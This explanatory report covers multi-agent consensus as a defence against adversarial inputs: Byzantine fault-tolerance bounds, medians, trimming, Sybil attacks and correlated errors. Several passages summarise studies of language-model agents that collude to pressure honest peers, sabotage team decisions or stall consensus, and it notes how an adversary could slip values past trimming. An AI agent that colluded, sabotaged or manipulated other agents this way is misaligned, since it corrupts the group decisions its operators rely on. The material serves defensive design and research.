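# Consensus among multiple agents as a defence against adversarial inputs, and where it fails

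## What cross-checking is and what kinds of attack it faces

Cross-checking means comparing reports from several sources and acting only on what they agree on. It protects a system against the failure or manipulation of any one source. Computer engineers have relied on it for decades. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote that, apart from using intrinsically reliable parts, the only way they knew to build a reliable computer was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. Designers now apply cross-checking to cars that compare a camera with a laser scanner, security software that polls several machine-learning models, vehicles that share their observations by radio, and groups of language-model agents that discuss a question before answering it.

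A member is one of the sensors, models, vehicles or agents whose reports the system compares. The aggregator is the rule or component that combines those reports into one result, such as a majority vote, a median, or a neural network trained to merge sensor readings. A member is honest if it reports what it measured or concluded, even if that is wrong. A Byzantine member may do anything, including sending different reports to different peers. The name comes from a story Lamport and colleagues used about Byzantine generals camped around an enemy city, some of whom are traitors.

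An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, describes how researchers made a sign-recognition model misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. In a digital image, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

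### Five thermometers

Suppose five thermometers hang in a room at about 20.5°C. Four read 20, 20, 21 and 21, and the fifth falsely reads 90. Their mean is 34.4, which is not close to any of the readings. Their median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 21.

| Situation | Readings (°C) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false reading | 20, 20, 21, 21, 90 | 34.4 | 21 |
| Two false readings | 20, 20, 21, 90, 90 | 48.2 | 21 |
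| Three false readings | 20, 20, 90, 90, 90 | 62.0 | 90 |
| Heater beside all five | 34, 35, 35, 35, 36 | 35.0 | 35 |

If the aggregator is a mean, an attacker who controls one thermometer controls the result. The four honest readings add up to 82, so an attacker who wants a mean of T sends 5T − 82; to get 25, he sends 43. If the aggregator is a median, he can barely change the result. If he sends 90 or 9,000, the median is 21, and if he sends −50, it is 20. With two false readings, the median is still within the range of the honest ones. With three, the attacker can set it to any value, because the median withstands outliers only while they are a minority, as *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) sets out in its proof.

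An attacker can also shift the result further when the honest members disagree more. If the four good thermometers had read 10, 15, 25 and 30, one false reading could have pushed the median to 15 or to 25. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) builds this into its definition of a robust aggregator. Let δ be the fraction of members that are Byzantine and ρ a measure of how far apart the honest reports lie. For every δ below a breakdown point, the expected squared distance between the aggregator's output and the honest average must stay below cδρ², where c is a constant that describes the aggregator's quality.

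Some groups have no central aggregator. Each member repeatedly replaces its own value with an average of everyone's, and the group drifts towards a common number. This is more fragile than taking a single mean. If the false thermometer keeps sending 90 and never updates, the other four stand at 34.4 after one round, 45.5 after two and about 82 after ten, and they eventually converge on 90. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found the same weakness in networks of learning agents, where one agent that ignored the updates and kept transmitting its own values could lead all the others to adopt policies that served its objective.

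### Three kinds of attack

The false reading of 90 is a single-source attack, meaning it enters through one member or one input channel. An attacker can do this without touching the device. In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), researchers aimed radio interference at ordinary temperature sensors. From three metres away, a transmitter of about three watts lowered an unshielded sensor's reading by roughly 56°C. From one metre, they could make a shielded sensor report temperatures they chose.

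A suspected case of tampering in Paris shows the risk of relying on one source without checking it against others. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, settled its bets on the city's daily high using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April 2026, after the afternoon temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and begun to fall, the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). One trader made more than $21,000. No other weather station in the area recorded the spike, according to an analysis cited in Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Police were still investigating a week later, and the use of a hair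 dryer was an unverified rumour. Whatever the cause, the reading would have been rejected if it had been compared with those from two or three neighbouring stations. Polymarket responded by moving its Paris bets to a different station, but still used only one.

A coordinated attacker controls several members and makes their false reports support one another, as when three thermometers all falsely read 90. He may have broken into real members, or he may have invented them by registering false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Either way, he wants a false consensus, in which enough members agree on an error that the aggregator treats it as the group's view. Language-model agents that talk to each other give him another way to get one, because, unlike thermometers, they may revise their answers after hearing the others. *GroupGuard* (2026), a study of such agents, describes attackers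 who endorse each other's statements and question anyone who disagrees, to pressure the honest agents to conform. Attackers who start as a minority may therefore become a majority.

If there are no false thermometers but a heater is placed beside the five good ones, each correctly reports that the air around it is at about 35°C. The mean and median agree and no reading stands out, but the group's result is more than fourteen degrees too high for the room. This attack manipulates one input that all members read. It produces a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several members fail in the same way. No rule for combining the readings can correct the error, because they contain no information about the room's true temperature. Image-recognition models given the same altered photograph have a similar weakness. Even when their designs differ, an adversarial example made for one model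 often causes errors in others, a tendency known as transfer. Using different kinds of input is not a complete defence either, since NIST cites work in which attackers manipulated every kind of input that a model received at the same time.

The attacks a system faces depend partly on its wiring. The interference in *Trick or Heat?* acts on the amplifier circuit behind the temperature probe. If five probes feed one amplifier, this interference can affect all five readings, so the probes count as a single member against this attack.

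### Agreement is not truth

Thermometers warmed by the same heater can agree perfectly on the wrong temperature. Lamport and colleagues distinguished agreement from correctness from the start. They wanted all loyal generals to decide on the same plan, and they wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They could state the first requirement exactly, but they called the second hard to formalize because it requires defining a bad plan, which they did not try to do. When they applied the problem to computers, they said that if an input device supplies meaningless values, their method guarantees only that every processor uses the same meaningless value. They advised installing several input devices, which helps when one radar is broken but not when a single cause, like the heater, distorts every reading.

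Disagreement does not prove that anyone is lying. Two of the good thermometers read 20 and two read 21. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) takes as one of its starting points that processors may have to agree on the value of a sensor that gives each of them a slightly different reading. An aggregator therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a careful attacker can keep a false report within that tolerance.

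Honest members can also agree on a wrong answer without any attacker. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) put 198 hard science questions to four language models from different families. On six of them, all four models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The study counts four of the six as real errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb the models shared. For example, when asked for an enthalpy of formation, all four gave it per mole when the expected answer was per gram. The value of a unanimous vote depends on whether the voters can err independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors make consensus among language models look stronger than it is.

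### Accidents and attackers

Three thermometers that fail at random are less dangerous than three controlled by an attacker. Suppose three out of five fail at random and show 5, 47 and 90, while the two good ones read 20 and 21. The median is 21, because the errors fell on both sides of the truth. An attacker would put all three errors on the same side, which would make the median one of the false readings.

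An attacker also undermines the calculation that makes redundancy look so safe. If each thermometer fails independently on one day in a thousand, a given three fail together about once in a billion days. That figure doesn't apply when someone tampers with all three, because the failures are no longer independent. Lamport and colleagues made the same distinction between random malfunction and deliberate attack when they discussed how processors could sign their messages. For random malfunction, it is enough that a faulty processor is very unlikely to produce another's valid signature by chance, but protecting signatures against what they called "malicious intelligence" is a problem in cryptography.

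So anyone who claims that a defence works has to specify which attackers it works against. NIST sorts attackers by knowledge, from those who can only query a model and see its answers to those who know everything about it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in use. For example, an attacker who knows that the aggregator is a median will try to tamper with enough thermometers to control the median, or use a heater to warm them all, rather than tamper with only one.

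### Accepting a false result, or reaching none

So far the group has always produced a number, but many systems can also return no result. Suppose the thermostat acts only when at least four of the five readings lie within two degrees of each other. One false reading does no harm. Two false readings at 90 leave only three that agree, so the thermostat gets no result, although the median would have been right. But an attacker now needs four false readings instead of three to plant a false result. The stricter rule makes it harder to plant a false result but easier to block a true one. If all five must agree, any single member can stop the system.

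NIST calls these two outcomes an integrity violation, where the system produces what the attacker wants, and an availability breakdown, where others cannot get timely and reliable service from it. A breakdown may be enough for an attacker. One attack strategy in *GroupGuard* is to reject everything outsiders say until the group can no longer decide. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), language-model agents had to converge on a number, and an insider cut the rate at which the honest agents reached consensus from 0.458 to 0.140. A defence can do similar damage without an attacker, and one that the study tested lowered the rate to 0.251.

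Which failure is worse depends on what the system does when it has no answer. Lamport and colleagues needed a default order for generals who received no message, and chose retreat. A thermostat without a reading can switch the heating off, but a car at speed has no such harmless default. Other systems refer the cases they can't settle to people, who then become the bottleneck. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector, made up of several models, that sent uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping and blurring.

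### Why consult peers at all

A member that ignores its peers avoids their lies, but it also misses anything they know that it does not. For example, a car coming the other way can detect a child hidden from a driver by a parked van. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of fifteen language models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But a majority vote of the fifteen did not capture this extra knowledge and scored 84.3%, worse than the best model alone.

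Aggregators that suppress outliers do so whether the outlier is lying or is the only member that is right. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) observed this in teams of language-model agents that had to rank items for survival on the Moon or at sea. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the result hardly suffered. They suspect that the dilution that protected the team from the saboteur also keeps such teams from making use of a real expert. Similarly, if the fifth thermometer in the earlier example (20, 20, 21, 21 and 90) is correct because a fire has just started beneath it, the median is still 21.

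### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs give the firmest answers about cross-checking because they cover every attacker who stays within stated limits, such as a maximum number of Byzantine members, including attackers nobody has thought of yet. They cannot show whether a real attacker will stay within those limits. A certified guarantee is a narrower kind of proof, which shows that no attack within a stated limit can change the output for one given input.

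Most voting schemes assume that members' errors are independent. Researchers test this by measuring how often members make the same mistake, but usually with no attacker present. An attacker who deliberately searches for shared weaknesses may find more than would appear by chance.

A successful attack experiment proves that a defence can fail under the conditions of the test, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attacker was weak. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks. Simulations let researchers test attacks that would be unsafe to try on a road, with as many vehicles as they like, but the results depend on how accurately the software models sensors, radio links and traffic. Experiments on language-model agents can show how persuasion spreads through a group, but a result for one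 set of models and instructions may not hold for another.

Incidents in deployed systems involve real attackers and stakes, but they are few, and the people who know most about them often have reasons to keep quiet. In the Paris case, Météo-France, the weather service that ran the sensor, confirmed that it had filed a complaint for tampering but declined to say more about the readings.

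## Proofs of how many dishonest members a group can tolerate

In a group without a central aggregator, each member computes the result itself from its peers' reports. A Byzantine member can then send 20 to one peer and 90 to another, and the two will compute different averages. Engineers at SRI International ran into this problem in the late 1970s while designing SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. Its processors had to agree on the time, sensor inputs and the results of diagnostic tests. According to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, the team first expected simple majority voting to be enough and only gradually realised that it was not. Lamport later wrote in a note on the paper that people at the time generally assumed three processors could survive the failure of one.

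### Why three members cannot tolerate one liar

Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a single sender. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and a method works if all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and, when the commander is loyal, that order is the one he sent. When every member has something to report, the group runs the method once with each member as commander.

A commander sends orders to two lieutenants, B and C. Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both to attack, but C is a traitor and tells B that his own order was to retreat. B must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. Now suppose that the commander is the traitor. He orders B to attack and C to retreat, and C truthfully tells B what he heard. B has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. C has an order to retreat and a report from B of an order to attack. For all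 C knows, the commander is loyal and B is lying, so he retreats, and the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

Exchanging more messages would not help the lieutenants, because the traitor can keep sending each of them whatever fits the story he has already told. The 1980 proof holds even if the number of messages is unlimited.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing f of the 3f roles. One traitor among the three would control at most f roles, which the method can handle, so the three could cope with one traitor. This is impossible, so no such method exists. A group of n members therefore needs n ≥ 3f + 1, where f, the fault bound, is the largest number of Byzantine members it must tolerate. It needs four members to tolerate one Byzantine member, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate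 three.

Lamport and colleagues showed that agreement is just as hard when the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. If three generals could do this, the commander could encode "attack" as one o'clock and "retreat" as two o'clock. A lieutenant who ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. Anyone in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either. This would give them exact agreement, which is impossible.

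### How four members manage it

With four members, two rounds of messages are enough. In the first round the sender gives his value to the other three, and in the second they tell each other what they received. Each then has three versions of the value and takes the majority, or a fixed default if all three differ.

If the sender is honest, each honest receiver gets the true value from the sender and again from the other honest receiver. The liar may pass on a false value, but the true one still has a two-to-one majority. If the sender is the liar, all three receivers are honest. The sender may give them different numbers, such as 20, 21 and 90, but they pass these on faithfully, so each ends up with the same three numbers and picks the same result.

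Tolerating more liars takes more rounds, because members must also pass on what they heard about other members' reports. The method needs f + 1 rounds to tolerate f liars, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee fewer. The number of messages also grows quickly. With ten members and three liars, distributing one member's value takes 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages in the last round alone, although members can bundle many of them.

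All this assumes that everyone can talk to everyone directly. If some members depend on others to relay their messages, agreement also depends on the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would cut some of the remaining ones off from others (or n − 1 if every pair has a direct link). Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that n members, f of them faulty, can reach agreement if and only if n exceeds 3f and the connectivity exceeds 2f. The second condition is needed because, if every message between two parts of a network passes through the same 2f members and f of them lie, the recipient can hear "attack" from f relays and "retreat" from the other f, and can't tell which half to believe.

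Ten members can tolerate three liars if they can all talk directly, but they cannot tolerate even one if they are arranged in a ring, because removing two members can split the ring, so its connectivity is only 2. The connectivity condition is necessary when all links work in both directions, but Tseng and Vaidya (2012) point out in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that it is not necessary when some links carry messages only one way.

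### What signatures change

The three generals fail because C can lie about what the commander told him. If the commander signs his orders with a digital signature that nobody can forge, C cannot produce a signed order to retreat that the commander never gave. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, B and C show them to each other, learn that he is the traitor, and apply the same fallback, such as retreating.

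With signatures, honest members can agree on what a given member said, however many liars there are. Signatures also relax the requirements on the network, which only has to let honest members reach each other through honest intermediaries. But members usually want to combine the reports into a decision, and for that the honest members must still outnumber the liars. If liars supply most of the values on the list, a majority vote or a median will give the liars' answer, even though every honest member has an identical copy of the list. This is why Lamport's note gives 2f + 1 as the number of processors that suffice with signatures, rather than any number.

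A signature shows who sent a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the report is true. A thermometer with a hair dryer pointed at it will still sign its reading of 90, and the 1980 proof explicitly allows a faulty processor to lie about its own value. Anyone who has seen a signed reading of 20 can also resend it later, when it may be out of date, so Lamport and colleagues recommend adding sequence numbers to the messages.

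### Why a trusted aggregator needs fewer members

When one trusted aggregator collects all the reports and takes their median, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f dishonest ones. The median of 2f + 1 readings has f readings on either side of it. If it were higher than every honest reading, then it and the f readings above it would all be false, but at most f readings can be false. The same argument shows that the median can't be lower than every honest reading, so it always lies within their range. With only 2f members, no rule can guarantee this. If two of the readings 20, 20, 90 and 90 are false, there is no way to tell which two from the numbers alone.

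The 3f + 1 result needs the extra f members because a liar can send different values to different peers. If liars can't do this, 2f + 1 members are enough, even without a central device. In *Consensus in Networked Multi-Agent Systems with Adversaries*, LeBlanc and Koutsoukos (2011) studied agents that all observe the same values, including those of the attackers, and continuously adjust their own. To stop an attacker from dragging the group along, as the false thermometer did, each agent ignores the f highest and f lowest values and moves towards the rest. This works whenever n exceeds 2f. With exactly 2f + 1 agents, only the median is left, so all the agents move towards it.

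This protection slows convergence. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos proved that when n agents guard against f attackers, the differences between honest agents shrink exponentially at a rate of n − 2f, compared with n when the agents ignore nothing. Five agents that guard against two attackers therefore converge at a fifth of the unprotected speed.

Making sure that every processor sees the same values is harder than it sounds. Lamport and colleagues considered connecting all the processors to the same wire and noted that a faulty input device could put a borderline voltage on it, which some processors would read as 0 and others as 1.

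### Combining intervals

A median treats every reading as exact, although sensors usually have a known margin of error. Keith Marzullo used that margin in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990). In his method, each member reports an interval, and an honest member's interval always contains the true value. If at most f of the n intervals are false, the true value must lie in at least n − f of them. The aggregator finds every point that at least n − f intervals cover and returns the shortest interval that contains all those points.

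Suppose there are three members, one of whom may be lying. The two honest members report [9, 11] and [10, 12], so the truth lies between 10 and 11. The attacker reports [11.5, 13]. The aggregator looks for points that at least two intervals cover, and finds them from 10 to 11 and from 11.5 to 12. It returns the interval that spans both, [10, 12], whose midpoint is 11 instead of 10.5. An aggregator can safely discard any interval that does not touch the result, since it cannot contain the truth. But the attacker's interval overlaps the result between 11.5 and 12, so the aggregator keeps it and the attacker goes undetected.

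The result still contains the truth, and what the attacker can damage is its precision. Marzullo proved three bounds on the width:

- If f is less than a third of n, the result is no wider than some honest interval.
- If f is at least a third but less than half of n, the result is no wider than some member's interval, but that member may be the attacker.
- If f is half of n or more, the result can have any width, because false intervals can then support one another without any honest one.

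The three members above fall under the second bound. If the attacker had reported [0, 100], the result would have been [9, 12], which is wider than either honest interval. Adding a fourth, honest member who reports [8.5, 10.5] brings the group under the first bound. Three intervals must now overlap, and the attacker can widen the result to at most [9, 11].

### Trimming for approximate agreement

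If an approximate answer is enough, members without an aggregator can avoid the elaborate relaying of the generals' method, even when a liar tells different members different things. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) requires the honest members to finish within any chosen distance of each other, at values within the range of their starting values. This takes 3f + 1 members, as Lamport and colleagues had shown it would, but each round is simple. Every member sends its current value to all the others and discards the f highest and f lowest of the values it receives (trimming). It then averages the lowest remaining value and every f-th value after it, which means all the remaining values when f is 1.

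Trimming keeps the values in range for much the same reason that a median does. If a false value remains at the upper end after trimming, the member has discarded f values at least as high. Liars supplied at most f values, including the one that remains, so at least one of the discarded values was honest, and the remaining false value is no higher than that honest one.

Suppose three honest members, A, B and C, hold the values 20, 22 and 24, and a dishonest member tries to keep their values apart by sending each of them a different number.

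| Member | Current value | Value from the liar | Left after trimming | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 90 | 22, 24 | 23 |
| B | 22 | 22 | 22, 22 | 22 |
| C | 24 | −50 | 20, 22 | 21 |

The gap between the two furthest apart has fallen from 4 to 2. Dolev and colleagues proved that the gap at least halves in every round, and that it shrinks faster when liars make up a smaller share of the group. With ten members and one liar, it shrinks by a factor of at least eight. They also proved that no other averaging rule that always stays within the range of the honest members' values can guarantee a faster reduction in a single round.

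The liar can still influence the result. If he sends 90 to everyone, all three honest members immediately agree on 23, which is one degree above their own average. He can also make them run unnecessary rounds, because each member decides how many to run from the spread of the values it first receives. To get within 0.1 of the others, B plans six rounds after seeing a spread of 4, while A plans ten after seeing a spread of 70. The extra rounds don't harm the result. The method also works when different members are dishonest at different times, as long as no more than f are active at once, so a member that an attacker has taken over can rejoin after it recovers.

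The results so far assume that every message arrives within a known time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a member can't distinguish a liar who stays silent from an honest peer who is slow, so it has to carry on after hearing from n − f members. Two honest members may then be working from quite different sets of values, and the method of Dolev and colleagues needs 5f + 1 members to compensate. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had already proved that exact agreement can't be guaranteed in such a network, even with only one faulty member.

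### Trimming in sparse networks

Drones in a swarm or sensors spread over a large area usually receive messages only from their neighbours. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) adapted trimming to this case with a rule called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). Each member looks at the neighbours' values above its own and discards the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It discards the f lowest of those below its own in the same way, then moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain. Members need no information about the network beyond their neighbours, whereas earlier methods for sparse networks required members to know several independent routes to one another.

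High connectivity is not enough to make this rule work. Suppose there are two groups of five. Within each group everyone hears everyone, and each member also hears one partner in the other group. The connectivity is 5, well above the 2f + 1 = 3 that Dolev's result requires for one liar. If f is 1 and everyone in one group starts at 20 while everyone in the other starts at 30, each member hears a single value that differs from its own and discards it as a possible lie, so the two groups never agree even though nobody is lying.

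LeBlanc and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property called robustness. The network has the required robustness if, for every two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one of these conditions holds: every member of the first group hears at least f + 1 members outside its own group; every member of the second group does; or at least f + 1 members of the two groups combined do. At least one member then always hears too many outsiders for trimming to discard them all. In the example, no member hears more than one outsider, so the network is not robust enough.

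Suppose at most f members misbehave, and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, as in a radio broadcast. W-MSR then brings the honest members to agreement if and only if the network has this property. LeBlanc and colleagues also worked out conditions for attackers who send different values to different neighbours, and for a limit of f attackers in each member's neighbourhood rather than in the whole network.

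Proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong. Lamport and colleagues wrote that they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, rebuilt the W-MSR proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step. They confirmed the theorem, but had to correct imprecise wording in its main statement and supply several missing steps. For example, the original paper had only outlined the proof that honest values never leave the honest range, whatever the shape of the network, so they proved it in full.

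### Sensors that measure different things

The methods above compare reports of the same quantity, but the sensors in a vehicle or a power grid often measure different quantities, such as position and speed, that physical laws connect. The state of such a system is the full set of quantities that determine how it will evolve. In *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2014), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi worked out when this state can be recovered even though an attacker controls some of the sensors.

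In their model, the state x changes according to a known rule, x(t + 1) = Ax(t), and the sensors report y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t). The matrix C describes what each sensor measures, and e(t) is whatever the attacker adds, which is zero for every honest sensor. The attacker controls the same f sensors throughout and can add anything to their readings. The starting state can be recovered if and only if, for every pair of different starting states, more than 2f sensors would give different readings at some point during the observation period. If two states differed on only 2f sensors, the attacker could take control of f of them and make them report what the other state would have produced. Half of the 2f sensors would then match one state and half the other, so the true state could not be determined, as with 2f relays or 2f thermometers.

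The system can therefore withstand an attack only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues showed that this condition is also sufficient for almost all choices of A and C, but exceptions are easy to build. For example, a cart that moves at a constant speed and carries three position sensors can withstand an attack on one, because any one of them, read twice, gives both position and speed. If two of them are replaced with speedometers, only one sensor measures position, and an attacker who controls it can make the cart appear to be anywhere.

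The result also assumes exact measurements and an exact model of the motion. Even when the state can be recovered, it may be hard to compute. The direct method looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the readings, and the number of sets to try grows rapidly with the number of sensors. The 2014 paper therefore proposes a faster optimisation method, which succeeds under stricter conditions.

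### Members an attacker can invent

Every limit so far compares the number of liars with the size of the group, so it matters who counts as a member. John Douceur examined this in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for networks of computers that strangers can join over the internet. A computer in such a network can't observe the machines or people behind the identities it deals with, and one machine can present many identities.

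Counting votes offers no protection if anyone can create new identities for free. Under the 3f + 1 rule, ten honest members can tolerate up to four liars, so an attacker with one laptop can void the guarantee by registering five false names. Ten false names would equal the number of honest members and void the guarantee for a median too. Signatures don't prevent this, because the attacker can create a valid key for each name.

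Douceur considered ways to make identities harder to create. A member could require each newcomer to solve a computational puzzle, which takes a real machine some time. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then pass as a hundred members. If the puzzles do not all run at the same time, he can solve them one after another and gain as many identities as he wants. Letting existing members vouch for new ones also fails once he has enough false members to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate. When an owner wires five thermometers to a box, the owner is that authority, but vehicles that exchange radio messages with strangers need someone else to certify identities.

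### What the proofs assume

The number of members is only one of the conditions that each method depends on.

| Method | Members needed | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Relaying unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | Connectivity above 2f; messages arrive in a known time; receivers know who sent them |
| Signed messages, then a vote | 2f + 1 | Nobody can forge an honest member's signature |
| Median by a trusted aggregator | 2f + 1 | The aggregator works correctly |
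| Marzullo's intervals | 2f + 1, or 3f + 1 for a result no wider than an honest interval | Honest intervals contain the truth |
| Trimming, messages on time | 3f + 1 | Every member hears every other |
| Trimming, unlimited delays | 5f + 1 | Messages between honest members eventually arrive |
| Secure state estimation | At least 2f + 1 | The state is recoverable without any 2f of the sensors; the model of the system is exact |

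The most important assumption is the fault bound f, which a designer has to choose in advance by judging how many members an attacker could compromise. The median of five thermometer readings tolerates two false readings, but if all five thermometers run software with the same flaw, someone who can break into one can break into all of them. Choosing a higher f for safety requires more members or, in a group of fixed size, discards more honest reports and slows agreement.

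The proofs also assume that honest members are correct, or wrong only within a stated margin. An honest sensor that has drifted out of calibration, so that its interval no longer contains the truth, counts toward the fault bound just as an attacker would. Several honest members that are wrong in the same way can exceed the bound with no attacker present, so it is important to know how often members share mistakes. Lamport and colleagues note that when members relay unsigned messages, a broken line between two processors looks the same as a faulty processor, so the bound has to cover both.

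The median and Marzullo's method depend on the aggregator, the device that combines the readings. An attacker who takes it over can announce any result, however many members are honest. A designer can install several aggregators, but a lying member can then send each one a different reading, so the aggregators have to solve the generals' problem among themselves to be sure they are working from the same list of readings.

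When the number of liars exceeds the bound, the group loses its guarantee but does not necessarily fail. An impossibility proof shows that some attack succeeds against any given method, but a real attacker may not find that attack or be able to carry it out. Harvard's *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a set of lecture notes on the proof about delayed messages, similarly explains that no algorithm can cope with every possible single failure, but one may still cope with many of them. The three generals, for example, can still agree if the traitor tells both his colleagues the same thing. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that groups of language-model agents using trimming kept reaching agreement after the number of attackers had passed the theoretical limit. The attackers had been pushing towards the extremes of the allowed range, where trimming removes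 values automatically, and Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could have proposed values inside the honest range instead.

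## Measurements of how often members make the same mistake

Honest members that make the same mistake can exceed a fault bound without any attacker. Researchers have measured how often members make the same mistake, first with separately written programs and more recently with language models.

### Independent and correlated votes

Suppose three members each err independently on 10% of questions. The majority is wrong if exactly two members err (probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (probability 0.001), so the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five such members the figure falls to 0.86%, and with nine to 0.09%.

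The Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem in 1785. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) states that if every voter does better than chance and votes independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. In the theorem's simplest form, the voters choose between two answers and are all equally accurate. If they are right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority vote less accurate.

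The theorem fails without independence. Suppose 5% of questions mislead all three members, and their other errors are independent. Each member still errs on 10% of questions, but the majority is now wrong on 5.8% of them instead of 2.8%. Adding members of the same kind cannot bring this below 5%, because the same questions would mislead them too.

The correlation ρ measures this overlap. It is 0 if members err independently and 1 if they always err together, and in the trap example it is about 0.47. To see what it does to a group, count each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0. If a member is right with probability p, its score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When errors are correlated, every pair of members also contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the average then becomes p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n,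 as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives. This is the variance that a smaller number of independent members would produce, called the effective number:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For fifteen members with a correlation of 0.53, the effective number is 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.53) = 15 / 8.42, or about 1.8. As n grows, the effective number rises towards a limit of 1/ρ, so a thousand such members would be equivalent to only about 1.9 independent ones.

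| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.53 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The effective number describes how much the average vote fluctuates, which differs from how often the majority is wrong. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the majority's error rate from this fluctuation by assuming that the votes follow a bell curve. In the trap example, this method predicts that a very large group would err on 2.6% of questions, but the true figure is 5%. The effective number is a useful warning, but it can make a group look safer than it is.

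### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the programs and uses the output that most of them produce. Supporters of the method expected programs written separately to fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran a large test of this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment, and each got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million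 random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. On some inputs eight of them failed, and a statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

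Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that, on average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million and a three-version system on 40. If the versions had failed independently, a three-version system would have failed on at most about 1.5 inputs per million (3 × 0.0007²). Voting therefore made the system about 17 times more reliable than a single version, rather than the nearly 500 times expected under independence.

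One reason for the overlap is that people find the same things difficult. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem they found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. But many of the joint failures came from different faults that caused errors on the same inputs. These faults seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

The experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. The critics, as quoted by Knight and Leveson, called the programming process casual and argued that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the test. They also cited their own six-version experiment, in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson answered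 that what matters is whether programs fail on the same inputs, not whether they contain the same faults, and that the UCLA team had not published the data needed to check this. They added that no controlled experiment had shown that a different development process would reduce joint failures.

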